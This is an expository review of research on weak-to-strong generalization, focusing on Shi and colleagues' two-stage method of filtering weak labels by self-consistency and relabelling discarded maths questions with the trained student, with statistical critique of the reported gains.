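# Reducing overfitting to weak labels in weak-to-strong generalization

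## Why a strong model learns its weak supervisor's errors

Weak-to-strong generalization is the machine learning problem of training a capable model when the only available labels (the answers it is trained to give) come from a less capable one. It stands in for a larger problem in AI safety. Companies shape the behaviour of their language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and the model is then trained towards the ones they prefer. That works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, they can't check most of it, and some of their ratings will be wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying this situation by analogy, with a small language model taking the person's place and supervising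 a large one.

Researchers hope that pretraining has already given the large model most of the relevant ability, so that the labels only have to indicate which task people want done. But training rewards the model for reproducing the labels, mistakes included. If it overfits to the weak labels by learning to reproduce their mistakes, its true accuracy ends up below what it could have reached. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this overfitting by discarding questions with doubtful labels and then having the trained large model answer them.

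### Three trainings and one ratio

Burns and colleagues' experiment has three rounds of fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a particular task. First, they fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers. This model then answers new questions, and its answers, right or wrong, are the weak labels. Second, they fine-tune a much larger model, the strong student, on those weak labels. Third, they fine-tune the large pretrained model on correct answers instead. Its score is the strong ceiling, roughly how well the student could have done with a perfect supervisor.

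Performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

For example, Shi and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to label questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, and trained the 70B model of the same series on the labels. The supervisor scored 74.8%, the student 75.2% and the ceiling 80.36%. The student therefore gained 0.4 points out of a possible 5.56, a PGR of 7.19%. That gain is about five of the test's 1,319 questions. Because the gap is so narrow, one extra point of accuracy raises PGR by 18 percentage points, so a large PGR can come from a small gain in accuracy when the two models start close together. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor and exceeds 100% if the student beats the ceiling.

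Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot answers people prefer. The models' pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students trained on weak labels without any special method beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by uneven amounts. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on the language tasks. Students usually recovered about 10% of it in reward modelling, and close to none in chess when the supervisors were smallest.

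PGR remains the standard measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand on chat preference data and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Their AI research agents then reached 0.97 on the same data, although one of the agents' best methods gave no clear gain when the team tried it at production scale.

### Copying without memorising

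A student that gave the same answer as its supervisor to every test question would get the same score, so its PGR would be zero. Plain training pushes the student toward this outcome because the objective measures only agreement with the weak labels. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the solution that best meets this objective is a perfect copy of the supervisor, so the student can outperform the supervisor only if training doesn't reach that solution.

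This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model sees the same examples many times and memorises accidental details that don't help it on new ones. A weak supervisor's errors are mostly systematic, because they come from the small model's limitations. For example, a supervisor that classifies film reviews by counting enthusiastic words will consistently misread sarcastic ones. A student can learn this error from examples it sees only once, then repeat it on new reviews. The damage can therefore begin within the first pass over the data (one epoch), before the model has seen any example twice.

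In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues found that the student's accuracy on true labels typically rose throughout training when the student was close in size to its supervisor. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before the end of the first epoch. To measure how much this drop mattered, they used true labels to find the point in each run where accuracy peaked. Stopping there added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling and about 15 on language tasks. They call this "cheating", since a real overseer of a superhuman model would have no true labels to check against. They also acknowledge that the peaks may be slightly too high, because picking the best point on a noisy curve partly selects for luck.

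In a second and perhaps more telling comparison on the language tasks, stopping training based on true labels still beat stopping based on weak labels by 10 points. A held-out set that contains the supervisor's errors is a poor guide to when to stop, because a student that copies those errors scores higher on it.

Agreement between student and supervisor gives more direct evidence that the student copies errors. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 test questions right, and the student gives the same answer on 80. At most 70 of those shared answers can be right, so at least 10 are shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in many runs, and they saw this copying in all three kinds of task and at every model size.

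Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. They trained all of these students to imitate their supervisors and did not stop any of them early. This finding does not fit easily with the explanation from Shi and colleagues, who attribute the problem to the "strong fit ability" of strong models. If a more powerful model simply fit everything better, larger students should have copied more of the errors.

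The two findings can both be true. The rise and fall in accuracy is measured against each student's own peak, so a larger student may lose more accuracy from its peak while still copying fewer errors than a smaller one. A wide gap can also come from a weaker supervisor, whose labels contain more mistakes to learn. Still, the result suggests that capacity isn't the whole explanation. Burns and colleagues suspect that much depends on how easy the errors are to imitate, and in their first experiments with artificial supervisors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

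Later evidence on model size is limited. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports agreement of 0.90 to 0.87 across student sizes under plain training. This difference is very small, and agreement includes both shared correct answers and shared errors.

Future models may copy human supervisors' errors more easily than the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments copied the errors of small models. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and become good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, but they get no comparable training in predicting a small language model's errors. Burns and colleagues list this difference among the main weaknesses of the analogy between their experiments and human supervision.

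### Which errors a student can shed

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) identifies exactly which errors a student inherits in a simplified setting with linear learners and squared error. In the paper's main case, the supervisor's error splits into a part that the student's features can express, e₁, and a remainder that they cannot, e₂. The supervisor's mean squared error is ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖². The student's is A + ‖e₁‖², where A is the error it would make even with correct labels. The student therefore inherits all of e₁ and none of e₂, and it has a lower error than its supervisor when ‖e₂‖² is larger than A.

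A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore does not determine how well a student learns from it. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 after training on one group's labels and 6 after training on the other's. The identity holds, for example, for a linear layer on top of a frozen network. It does not carry over to fine-tuning a whole language model, where the features change.

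Shi and colleagues rely on a different theory, from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). It distinguishes between a student getting right some of the training questions that its supervisor labelled wrongly (*pseudolabel correction*) and doing well on the kinds of question that its supervisor left unlabelled (*coverage expansion*). Both rest on the idea that similar questions tend to have the same answer. If a wrongly labelled question has many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases, a student that treats neighbours alike will tend to answer it correctly despite the wrong label.

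The bound for pseudolabel correction needs some notation:

- S is the set of questions that have a weak label, and Sᵢ is the part of S whose true answer is class i.
- αᵢ is the share of Sᵢ that the supervisor labelled wrongly. It must lie between 0 and one half.
- f is the student, y the true label and ỹ the weak label. So err(f, y | Sᵢ) is the student's true error rate on Sᵢ, and err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ) is the share of Sᵢ on which it departs from the weak label.
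- The student is *robust* at a question if it gives the same answer there as at every neighbour of that question.
- c measures *expansion*, meaning how well the correctly labelled questions connect to the wrongly labelled ones.

There are two conditions. The first defines c. Take the correctly labelled questions in Sᵢ on which some possible student is both right and robust. If they make up more than a share q of all the correctly labelled questions there, their neighbours must include more than c times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. The threshold q has to be below ¾(1 − 2αᵢ). The second condition concerns the student actually trained: the share of Sᵢ on which it departs from the weak label, or is not robust, may be at most (1 − αᵢ + 3cαᵢ)/4. Then

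err(f, y | Sᵢ) ≤ (2αᵢ / (1 − 2αᵢ)) · P(f not robust | Sᵢ) + err(f, ỹ | Sᵢ) + αᵢ(1 − 3c/2)

The right-hand side is small when c is large and the student is robust almost everywhere and stays close to the weak labels. The last term is negative when c exceeds two thirds. Without any theory, one could only bound the student's error by its disagreement with the weak labels plus αᵢ, so the factor (1 − 3c/2) reflects the correction.

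It may look odd that staying close to the weak labels *helps*, given everything above about copying. But a student that copied every label would have to switch its answer between neighbours wherever a right label sits next to a wrong one. With good expansion that happens on so many questions that the student fails the second condition, and the bound no longer applies to it. The theorem covers students that fit the weak labels well but cannot fit the mistakes without giving up consistency. (When Shi and colleagues restate the theorem, they drop the split by class and write "prediction errors" where the original has disagreement with the weak label. The original conditions are the ones to use.)

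Lang and colleagues tested the bound on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. The errors below are the worst of five training runs, and the bound comes from a slightly tighter version of the theorem.

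| True class | Supervisor's error (αᵢ) | Expansion (c) | Student's departure from weak labels | Bound on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.848 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.497 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

On negative reviews, the student cut its supervisor's error rate by well over half. On positive reviews, where expansion was weaker, it did slightly worse than its supervisor, which the bound allowed. The student also showed coverage expansion. Its error on reviews that the rule left unlabelled was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

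This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one coarse rule and one linear classifier, and Lang and colleagues could only approximate c with a heuristic search. Shi and colleagues use the theory to explain results on multi-step maths problems, but they don't measure c on those problems. It is also not obvious what counts as a neighbour of a maths problem, since changing one number can change the answer.

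### How many labels, and how long to train

Lang and colleagues' theorem takes the finished student as given. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze the training itself, in an artificial setting simple enough for proofs. Each input contains noise and two signals that reveal its class, and each signal is either easy or hard. The supervisor is a linear network that can only use easy signals, so when both signals are hard it guesses and is right about half the time. In their simulation, 30% of inputs had only hard signals, so the supervisor's accuracy should have been about 85%. It measured 85.1%.

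The student is a small nonlinear network that could in principle learn both easy and hard signals. It can learn the hard signals from inputs that contain one of each, because the supervisor uses the easy signal to label these inputs correctly and the student can train on the correct labels.

Whether it does so depended on the number of weakly labelled examples:

- With 75 examples, the student fitted every training label but stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy on new inputs. Oh and colleagues call this *harmful overfitting*.
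- With 2,000, it passed its supervisor on new inputs even though training had again run until it fitted the labels. This is *benign overfitting*: the student still memorises the wrong labels, but it has learned the signals well enough that the memorised noise does little harm elsewhere.
- With 20,000, it reached nearly perfect accuracy early on, while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. Further training then made it worse.

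A proof covers the first two cases. The outcome depends on the ratio n·p²·‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d), where n is the number of examples, p the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, ‖ν‖ the strength of the hard signal, σ the strength of the noise and d the dimension of the data. The overfitting is benign when the ratio is above some constant and harmful when it is below a similar constant. With the simulation's settings, the ratio is about 0.5 for 75 examples and 13.5 for 2,000.

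The explanation for the late decline in the third case seems plausible but has not been proven. An example contributes less to the gradient as the student comes to fit its label. Early in training, the correctly labelled majority dominates the gradient. Once the student fits those examples, most of the gradient comes from the wrongly labelled hard ones, and learning them undoes part of what it has learned. The decline looks a lot like the curves that Burns and colleagues saw in reward modelling. The cause may be the same, but a toy network can't confirm that.

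Oh and colleagues also tested a modified version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 500 weak labels, the student did worse than its supervisor (84.6% against 86.1%). With 1,000 it did better (88.3% against 85.9%), but by 2,500 its lead had shrunk to 0.7 points. This pattern fits the theory, but the shrinking lead is weak evidence because the student's scores varied by one to four points across five runs.

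Work from 2026 mostly supports the view that timing matters. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student with good pretraining quickly outperformed its supervisor, one with poor pretraining never did, and long fine-tuning eventually fitted the supervisor's systematic errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) derives a window for stopping training, which exists because the student learns the task before it absorbs the noise in its teacher. But if the teacher cannot represent part of the task, no stopping time gives more than a constant-factor improvement. Oh and colleagues' student overcame a similar limit only because some inputs paired the hard signal with an easy one.

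More weak labels sometimes help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds one regime in which the student improves on its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a bounded range, and another in which extra labels help if the student is wide enough.

Based on their analysis, Oh and colleagues suggest selecting training examples that have a correct weak label and still contain something the supervisor could not have learned. Dropping the supervisor's low-confidence labels helps meet the first condition, but it may well work against the second, because those labels are often for the hard questions.

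## Stage one: keeping only the answers the weak model repeats

Shi and colleagues built their method around this conflict between correct labels and hard questions. They work at Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and released the paper in March 2025 before publishing it at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. They argue that a student needs both supervision quality (a high share of correct training labels) and question quality (training questions that keep the difficulty and range of topics of the original set). Stage one raises supervision quality, but past a certain point it also lowers question quality.

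### From ten answers to a training set

The main experiments use two pairs of models: Llama 3 8B Instruct supervises Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervises DeepSeek 67B. Shi and colleagues use the small chat models as released, without first fine-tuning them on correct answers. The students are pretrained models without chat training. The training data consists of about 7,000 questions from GSM8K and 6,000 from MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5.

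Stage one then goes as follows:

1. The supervisor answers each question ten times, writing out its reasoning step by step. The sampling is slightly random, so the answers can differ.
2. The most frequent final answer becomes the weak label.
3. The number of samples that gave this answer, divided by ten, is the supervisor's self-consistency confidence.
4. Questions whose confidence reaches a chosen threshold go into training set A. The rest wait for stage two, in which the trained student answers them.
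5. The strong model trains on set A for two epochs.

Suppose seven of the ten samples end in 42, two in 36 and one in 48. The label is 42, with 70% confidence, so the question passes a threshold of 70% but not one of 80%.

The filter works because a maths problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so careless mistakes tend to produce different answers while correct solutions agree. In the experiments, label accuracy rose steadily with the threshold. The filter is weakest against systematic errors, because a supervisor that misreads a phrase the same way every time will give the same wrong answer ten times, and that label passes even a 100% threshold.

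### Where the filter stops helping

The table shows each student's accuracy in per cent, with its supervisor and strong ceiling for comparison. Shi and colleagues give no result for DeepSeek on MATH at 100%.

| Threshold | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.8 | 23.8 | 48.36 | 11.4 |
| No filter | 75.2 | 27.2 | 62.39 | 16.8 |
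| 30% | 79.37 | 27.2 | 68.68 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 79.51 | 29.8 | 70.96 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 78.99 | 30.0 | 69.74 | 17.6 |
| 60% | 80.07 | 31.4 | 70.35 | 15.8 |
| 70% | 80.28 | 34.4 | 71.11 | 16.4 |
| 80% | 80.06 | 33.2 | 69.14 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 80.13 | 32.6 | 68.38 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.16 | 22.6 | 67.55 | – |
| Strong ceiling | 80.36 | 33.2 | 75.66 | 19.6 |

Llama 3 on MATH shows the pattern most clearly. Accuracy climbs from 27.2% without a filter to 34.4% at the 70% threshold, a PGR of 113%. At 100% it falls to 22.6%, which is lower than the supervisor's own score, even though the labels are at their most accurate. (The paper's prose gives 18.2% and 34.0% for the unfiltered and 70% students, but the reported PGRs match only the figures in the table.)

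The MATH test has 500 questions, so the standard error of a score is about two points, or ten questions. The six-question difference between the 70% and 80% thresholds could easily be chance, but the 59-question drop from the peak to the 100% threshold is too large to put down to chance.

On GSM8K, the Llama 3 student's score barely depends on the threshold, varying by at most 1.3 points between 30% and 90%. A 30% threshold already adds 4.17 points, compared with 5.08 for the best threshold. That is odd if filtering causes the improvement, because a 30% threshold should remove very little. A supervisor that gets three quarters of these questions right will almost always produce at least three matching answers out of ten.

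The majority vote is a more likely cause. Each label in set A is the most common of the weak model's ten answers, while Shi and colleagues describe the unfiltered baseline only as training directly on the weak model's answers. If that means one answer per question, the baseline's labels were worse even before filtering. Filtering also discards badly formatted answers, which could help too. A run with majority labels and no threshold would settle this, but they don't report one. But on MATH, the Llama 3 student gains nothing at a 30% threshold and improves only as the threshold rises, so the filter itself seems to cause the improvement there.

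DeepSeek on MATH needs a much looser filter. The best threshold is 30%, thresholds of 60% and above do worse than no filter, and at 90% the student beats its supervisor by only three questions. The 30%, 40% and 50% thresholds kept the same order when Shi and colleagues retested those students on the full 5,000-question MATH test, but the PGR at 30% fell from 120% to 99%, so the student no longer appeared to beat the strong ceiling.

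This is probably because the DeepSeek supervisor gets only 11.4% of MATH questions right and seldom repeats an answer. If a model gives its most common answer to a question half the time, that answer has about a 95% chance of appearing at least three times in ten samples, but only a 1% chance of appearing at least nine times. A strict threshold would therefore keep little beyond the supervisor's answers to the few questions that are very easy for it. Even an answer that a model gives nine times out of ten has only a 35% chance of appearing in all ten samples, which may be why the 100% threshold hurts the Llama 3 pair as well.

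Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold varies a lot between tasks, and they leave selecting it automatically to future work. Choosing it by test score requires true labels, which is also a drawback of Burns and colleagues' early stopping.

Stage one helps little outside maths. Shi and colleagues also tried three classification tasks with Qwen models from Alibaba, filtering on the supervisor's output scores instead of on repeated answers. On science questions (SciQ), the filter added 0.4 and 0.8 points for the two students. On paraphrase detection (PAWS), every threshold left the 7B student slightly below its unfiltered score, and the 14B student gained 0.3 points at best. On moral judgements about justice, the best gains were about one point. Shi and colleagues attribute these weak results to the use of output scores. The answer format probably matters too, because when a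 question has only two possible answers, all wrong answers to it are the same.

### What a strict filter removes

Shi and colleagues attribute the decline at high thresholds to the remaining questions being easier and less varied. As the threshold rises, the average difficulty level of the MATH questions in set A falls from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share on counting and probability falls from 10.79% to 4.31%. The student therefore trains on few hard problems and few from the rarer topics, though the test includes both. In the terms of Lang and colleagues' theory, filtering helps pseudolabel correction but undermines coverage expansion, because the labelled questions no longer resemble the ones left out.

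Other filters also remove hard problems more often than easy ones. *DART-Math* (2024) found that a widely used training set, built by sampling solutions to MATH problems and keeping the correct ones, was missing more than half of the level 5 problems. *FLAMES* (2025) applied a filter meant to remove unsolvable problems to 500 solvable, human-written MATH problems. The filter kept 86% of the level 1 problems but only 50.7% of the level 5 problems.

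### Easier questions or fewer questions?

A strict filter also makes the training set smaller, and Shi and colleagues do not separate the two effects. Size could matter a great deal, as it did in Oh and colleagues' simulation. A smaller set also means less training. With batches of 128 questions and two epochs, 6,000 questions give about 94 model updates, while 600 would give about nine. The obvious control is to train on a random selection of questions the same size as set A at each threshold.

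There is good evidence that easy questions can teach a model a lot about hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models given easy examples with models given equally many hard ones, testing both on hard questions. Their measure resembles PGR, but it starts from the same model with no examples instead of from a weaker supervisor:

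Supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained score − untrained score) / (hard-trained score − untrained score)

In "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks", easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave on hard test questions. This range covers four question-answering datasets, mostly with Llama 2 70B given eight or ten examples in its prompt. The results suggest that the model already learned the skills in pretraining and that a few examples of any difficulty can bring them out. One result also supports filtering, because on college science questions, easy examples with 10% wrong labels improved the model more than hard examples with 20% wrong labels.

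However, when Hase and colleagues fine-tuned the model instead of prompting it, easy examples worked less well on hard GSM8K questions, which are closest to the task here. The benefit also shrank as the training examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the performance gap, while training on third-grade examples recovered 57%.

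Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide a more direct comparison in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They fine-tuned 7B and 34B maths models on MATH problems from levels 1 to 3 only, then on all five levels, and tested them on 500 MATH questions across all levels. Leaving out levels 4 and 5, which make up a little over half of the problems, lowered scores by between 0.8 and 3.2 points. Given how many problems MATH has at each level, their easy problems averaged about level 2.2. The strictest set A was harder, with an average level of 2.66, yet the Llama 3 student lost 11.8 points after training on it. Sun and colleagues used different models and better solutions, but the contrast suggests that a lower average level cannot explain the whole collapse. The shrinking size of the training set probably explains much of it.

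The best counter-evidence comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They rated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)), where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. They split each of six datasets into ten equal parts by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one part at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest on parts of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, sometimes until the model did worse than before fine-tuning. Because the parts were the same size, the amount of training data cannot explain this pattern. However, each part of GSM8K or MATH held only about 132 questions, and the models had already had instruction training,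 so they had less to gain than the pretrained students in stage one.

Kordi and colleagues also found that human difficulty ratings are a poor match for how difficult questions are for models. In MATH, the number of reasoning steps had almost no correlation with difficulty for models (−0.08). This weakens the comparison with Sun and colleagues, because a confidence filter selects questions that are easy *for the supervisor*. A set with an average level of 2.66 may cover a much narrower range of difficulty for a model than that number suggests.

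*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) comes close to providing the missing control. It trained Llama 3 8B on sets of 2,500 GSM8K questions and varied the share of hard ones. A larger share generally made the model more consistent, meaning that when it could solve the harder version of a problem, it more reliably solved the easier version too. But a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy questions made it more consistent than hard questions alone. So the composition of a training set affects consistency even at a fixed size, although consistency is not the same as accuracy.

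Results from 2026 vary with the training method. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems helped with hard ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method used in stage one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, gives mixed results. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training on easy tasks raised a 7B model's score on hard online shopping tasks by 60.1 points. However, *POPE* (2026) found no useful transfer from easy maths problems to hard ones. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a learned filter that favoured easier questions still produced strong students.

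### What the worked steps contribute

In stage one, the student trains on full worked solutions. To see whether this matters, Shi and colleagues repeated the unfiltered GSM8K experiment with only the final answers. The supervisor scored 14.6%, the student 13.64% and the ceiling 30.93%. PGR fell from 7.19% with worked solutions to −5.87% without them. They conclude that worked steps let the student check the reasoning and learn how to break a problem down.

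The experiment only weakly supports that. The student answered about five more questions correctly than its supervisor with worked steps, and about 13 fewer without them. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The MATH half of the test is unusable because its supervisor and ceiling scores without reasoning are identical to those for GSM8K, apparently through a copying mistake.

*Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) gives better evidence that the steps matter. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on solutions either to hard maths problems or to easier subtasks taken from them. On several benchmarks, hard solutions with 90% wrong final answers beat subtask solutions that were all correct. The share of faulty steps mattered more than the share of wrong answers. About 90% of the hard solutions from both GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Command-R, a Cohere model, had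 wrong final answers. But when the researchers checked 60 wrong solutions from each by hand, they found that 11.7% of GPT-4o-mini's steps were faulty, against 40% of Command-R's. Students trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions scored 44.8% on MATH, and those trained on Command-R's scored 32.8%.

This suggests that some of the hard questions a filter discards would have been worth keeping, even those with wrong answers. But the result depends on the supervisor. GPT-4o-mini is better at maths than the 8B model it was teaching, so this was not weak supervision in the usual sense. With an older version of Command-R as the supervisor, whose steps were faulty 62.6% of the time, training on the hard solutions gave worse results than training on the subtasks on four of five benchmarks.

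Self-consistency confidence counts only final answers, so it doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind them. If the supervisor reasons well about a hard problem but makes a different arithmetic slip in each sample, its answers disagree and the problem is filtered out. But a solution that uses a wrong method stays in training set A if that method gives the same number every time.

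## Stage two: having the trained student answer the discarded questions

A strict filter leaves the student with few hard problems to learn from, so stage two puts some of them back with new answers. Shi and colleagues have the stage-one student answer the questions that the supervisor was unsure about, because the student usually outperforms the supervisor.

### Building training set B

1. The stage-one student writes several worked solutions to each discarded question.
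2. A majority vote gives the new label and its confidence, as in stage one.
3. Questions whose confidence reaches a second threshold go into training set B. The rest stay out.
4. The original pretrained strong model then trains afresh on sets A and B together.

The last step starts from the original model, so the stage-one student's errors can reach the final student only through the labels in set B. The method takes a lot of compute, because a model of about 70B parameters has to generate many solutions, and restarting from the original model means fine-tuning it twice. Shi and colleagues fine-tune all of its weights both times, using 64 high-end graphics processors.

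This is a form of *self-training*, in which a model learns from labels it produced. The student wrote all the labels in set B, though the supervisor influenced them by teaching the student. Stage two doesn't check these labels against an outside source, so it can help only if the student's consistent answers are usually right.

Suppose the student answers 1,000 discarded questions. It is consistently right on 300 and consistently wrong on 100. On the other 600 its answers vary, and the most frequent answer is right on 120. The filter keeps the 400 consistent answers as labels, and 75% of them are right. Without the filter, 42% of the 1,000 labels would be right. But the final student still trains on the 100 consistent errors as if they were correct. Shi and colleagues do not report how accurate the labels in set B were.

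Set B also restores only part of the lost difficulty, because the second filter removes the questions that the student finds hardest. In Shi and colleagues' plots for Llama 3, the average MATH level after stage two reaches about 3.2 at most, below the original 3.48.

The second filter matters on GSM8K, the only benchmark where they tested stage two without it. With a stage-one threshold of 60%, the Llama 3 student scored 80.07%. Adding set B raised this to 81.50%, while adding every relabelled question lowered it to 78.84%. The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because 81.50% is the best score from four second-filter thresholds and 78.84% is from a single run. But at each of the four stage-one thresholds they tested, the worst filtered run still beat the unfiltered one, though in one case by a single question.

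A third round added little. Shi and colleagues had the DeepSeek stage-two student answer the discarded questions again, then trained on the enlarged set. The best threshold for each benchmark added 0.83 points on GSM8K (11 questions) and 0.6 points on MATH (three questions). The other four thresholds they tried did not improve on stage two.

### How much stage two adds

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGR in brackets. Each "best" column shows the threshold, or pair of thresholds, with the highest test score.

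| Setting | No filter | Best stage one | Best stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.20 (7.2%) | 80.28 (98.6%) | 81.50 (120.5%) |
| Llama 3, MATH | 27.2 (36.2%) | 34.4 (112.8%) | 35.2 (121.3%) |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.39 (51.4%) | 71.11 (83.3%) | 72.94 (90.0%) |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8 (65.9%) | 21.2 (119.5%) | 21.8 (126.8%) |

Stage one produces more than 80% of the gain in every setting. On MATH, it accounts for 7.2 points of the Llama 3 student's 8.0-point gain.

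On MATH, the best stage-two result beats the best stage-one result by four questions out of 500 for Llama 3 and three for DeepSeek. If two equally good students got different results on 50 of the 500 questions, and each of those questions was equally likely to favour either student, the gap between their totals would have a standard deviation of √50, or about seven questions. Both gains are smaller than this, so neither is evidence of a real improvement.

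The gains on GSM8K are larger, at 16 of 1,319 questions for Llama 3 and 24 for DeepSeek. If two students differed on 150 of these questions, the standard deviation of the difference in their scores would be about 12 questions. The DeepSeek gain would then be borderline, at about two standard deviations, and the Llama 3 gain could easily be due to chance.

Choosing thresholds by test score inflates the best results, especially for stage two. In each setting, Shi and colleagues tried seven or eight thresholds for stage one, but between 13 and 16 pairs of thresholds for stage two. If every run were equally good and chance moved each score by about one point, the best of 15 runs would still beat the best of eight by about 0.3 points on average.

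It is more informative to compare every stage-two student with the stage-one student that labelled its set B:

| Setting | Stage-two runs that beat their own stage one | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 16 of 16 | +0.75 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 4 of 15 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 12 of 16 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 8 of 13 | +0.1 |

Stage two probably helps on GSM8K. The direction of the effect is consistent, although the 16 runs in each row are far from independent because they share four stage-one students and one set of test questions. For Llama 3 on MATH, stage two usually made the student worse. Shi and colleagues write that stage two "consistently improves performance across all filtering thresholds", but this holds only if one picks the best second threshold for each stage-one threshold.

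A likely reason for the difference is that the student's consistency is weaker evidence of a correct answer on harder problems. The Llama 3 stage-one students get about 80% of GSM8K questions right but only about a third of MATH questions, and the discarded questions are harder than average. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, so the majority answers stage two relies on are less reliable for the discarded questions.

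Stage two made little difference on the classification tasks. Across 16 runs on paraphrase detection and moral judgement, Shi and colleagues found changes between −0.68 and +0.77 points, and the gains on science questions were similarly small.

### The larger MATH test

Shi and colleagues recognise that 500 questions may be too few, and their retest on the full MATH test also included ten DeepSeek students from stage two. The highest PGR fell from 127% to 111%, but the best stage-two student's lead over the best stage-one student grew from 0.6 to 1.34 points, or 67 questions. If the two students differed on 500 of the 5,000 questions, the standard deviation of that lead would be about 22 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

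Choosing the thresholds by their scores on the small test doesn't explain the gain from stage two either. The stage-two student trained with the pair that scored highest on that test (30%, then 40%) still beat its stage-one counterpart by 0.94 points on the large test. Nine of the ten retested stage-two students beat their stage-one counterparts, and the average gain across all ten was 1.6 points.

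This is the best evidence that stage two works, but it covers only part of the results. The retest left out three DeepSeek runs with stricter second thresholds, all of which had scored below their own stage-one results on the small test. It also left out Llama 3, whose students usually got worse on MATH. The retest included no unfiltered student, so it can't show the combined gain from both stages on the larger test.

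### How a student can beat its ceiling

In three of the four settings, the best stage-two student scored higher than the strong ceiling. This is possible because the ceiling is the score of one training run on the dataset's reference solutions, not a limit on what the strong model can do.

Part of the lead may be luck, since the tables compare one ceiling run with the best of many stage-two runs. The best Llama 3 student led by 15 questions on GSM8K and by 10 on the small MATH test, where the best DeepSeek student led by 11. But on the larger MATH test, the best DeepSeek student was still 59 questions ahead.

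The solutions themselves may also matter. People wrote the reference solutions, often briefly, while the models were prompted to reason step by step. A model might learn more from solutions that spell out each step or resemble its own writing. The supervisors are released chat models that their makers had already trained extensively, so their solutions could teach skills that the reference solutions don't.

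Shi and colleagues do not test these explanations. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same 43,500 maths problems, once with long reasoning traces and once with final solutions only. When they then applied reinforcement learning with very few examples or with majority-vote labels, only the models trained on the traces improved substantially. So the form of a solution can matter even when the problems are the same. However, the experiment varied how much reasoning the solutions contained, not whether a person or a model wrote them.

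A fairer ceiling would use only model-written solutions whose final answers match the reference answers. If the stage-two student still scored higher, the form of the solutions could not explain its lead.

### When a model learns from its own answers

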